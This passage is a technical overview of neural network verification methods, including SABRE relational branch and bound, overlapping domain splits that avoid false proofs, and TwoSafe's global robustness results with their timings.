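Bisection can find R(τ) too, given a verifier that checks a global distance δ for a tolerance τ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SABRE. When its bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem by which of the two copies of the network has the larger input to a chosen unit. In a tiny example, splitting on whether a unit is active bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the difference between the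 copies raises the lower bound to −0.067 and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

SABRE solved more of the 817 problems than the baselines, including branch and bound on ordinary units, and was more efficient. It is sound but incomplete, because knowing which copy of a unit has the larger value does not determine whether the unit is active in either copy. A bisection with SABRE could therefore end with a wide interval.

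Splitting the domain can produce false proofs. If a verifier cuts the step function's domain at 0.5 and checks each part separately, the output is constant in each part, so both look safe. The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 fall in different parts, so the verifier never compares them. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, avoid this by making the parts overlap enough to keep every such pair together in at least one part.

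The tool TwoSafe checks labels at a fixed δ. In one version of the condition it checks, two nearby inputs must receive the same label whenever the network is confident about both. The largest network it was tested on recognises human activities from 561 sensor features and has 500 ReLU units. The previous tool for this kind of condition had been tested on networks with at most 15. At δ = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the condition for a confidence threshold of 90% and found a counterexample at 60%, each in about 11 seconds. At 70% and 80% it timed out after two hours.

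A higher confidence threshold leaves fewer pairs to check. One test used a collision-avoidance network with 300 units, on a restricted part of its input space and with δ = 0.001. The proof took 6,914 seconds at a threshold of 60% and 146 seconds at 99%. Athavale and colleagues suggest a system could pass its low-confidence predictions to a person.

A global guarantee can be stricter than an application needs. Almost every possible 28 by 28 image looks like static, and a model's sensitivity to small changes in such images can determine the global radius even if the model never receives one in use. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that a verifier could in theory check only meaningful inputs, but that these generally have no formal description. In the car-following study, Wang and colleagues narrowed the domain by giving each pixel its own lower and upper limit.
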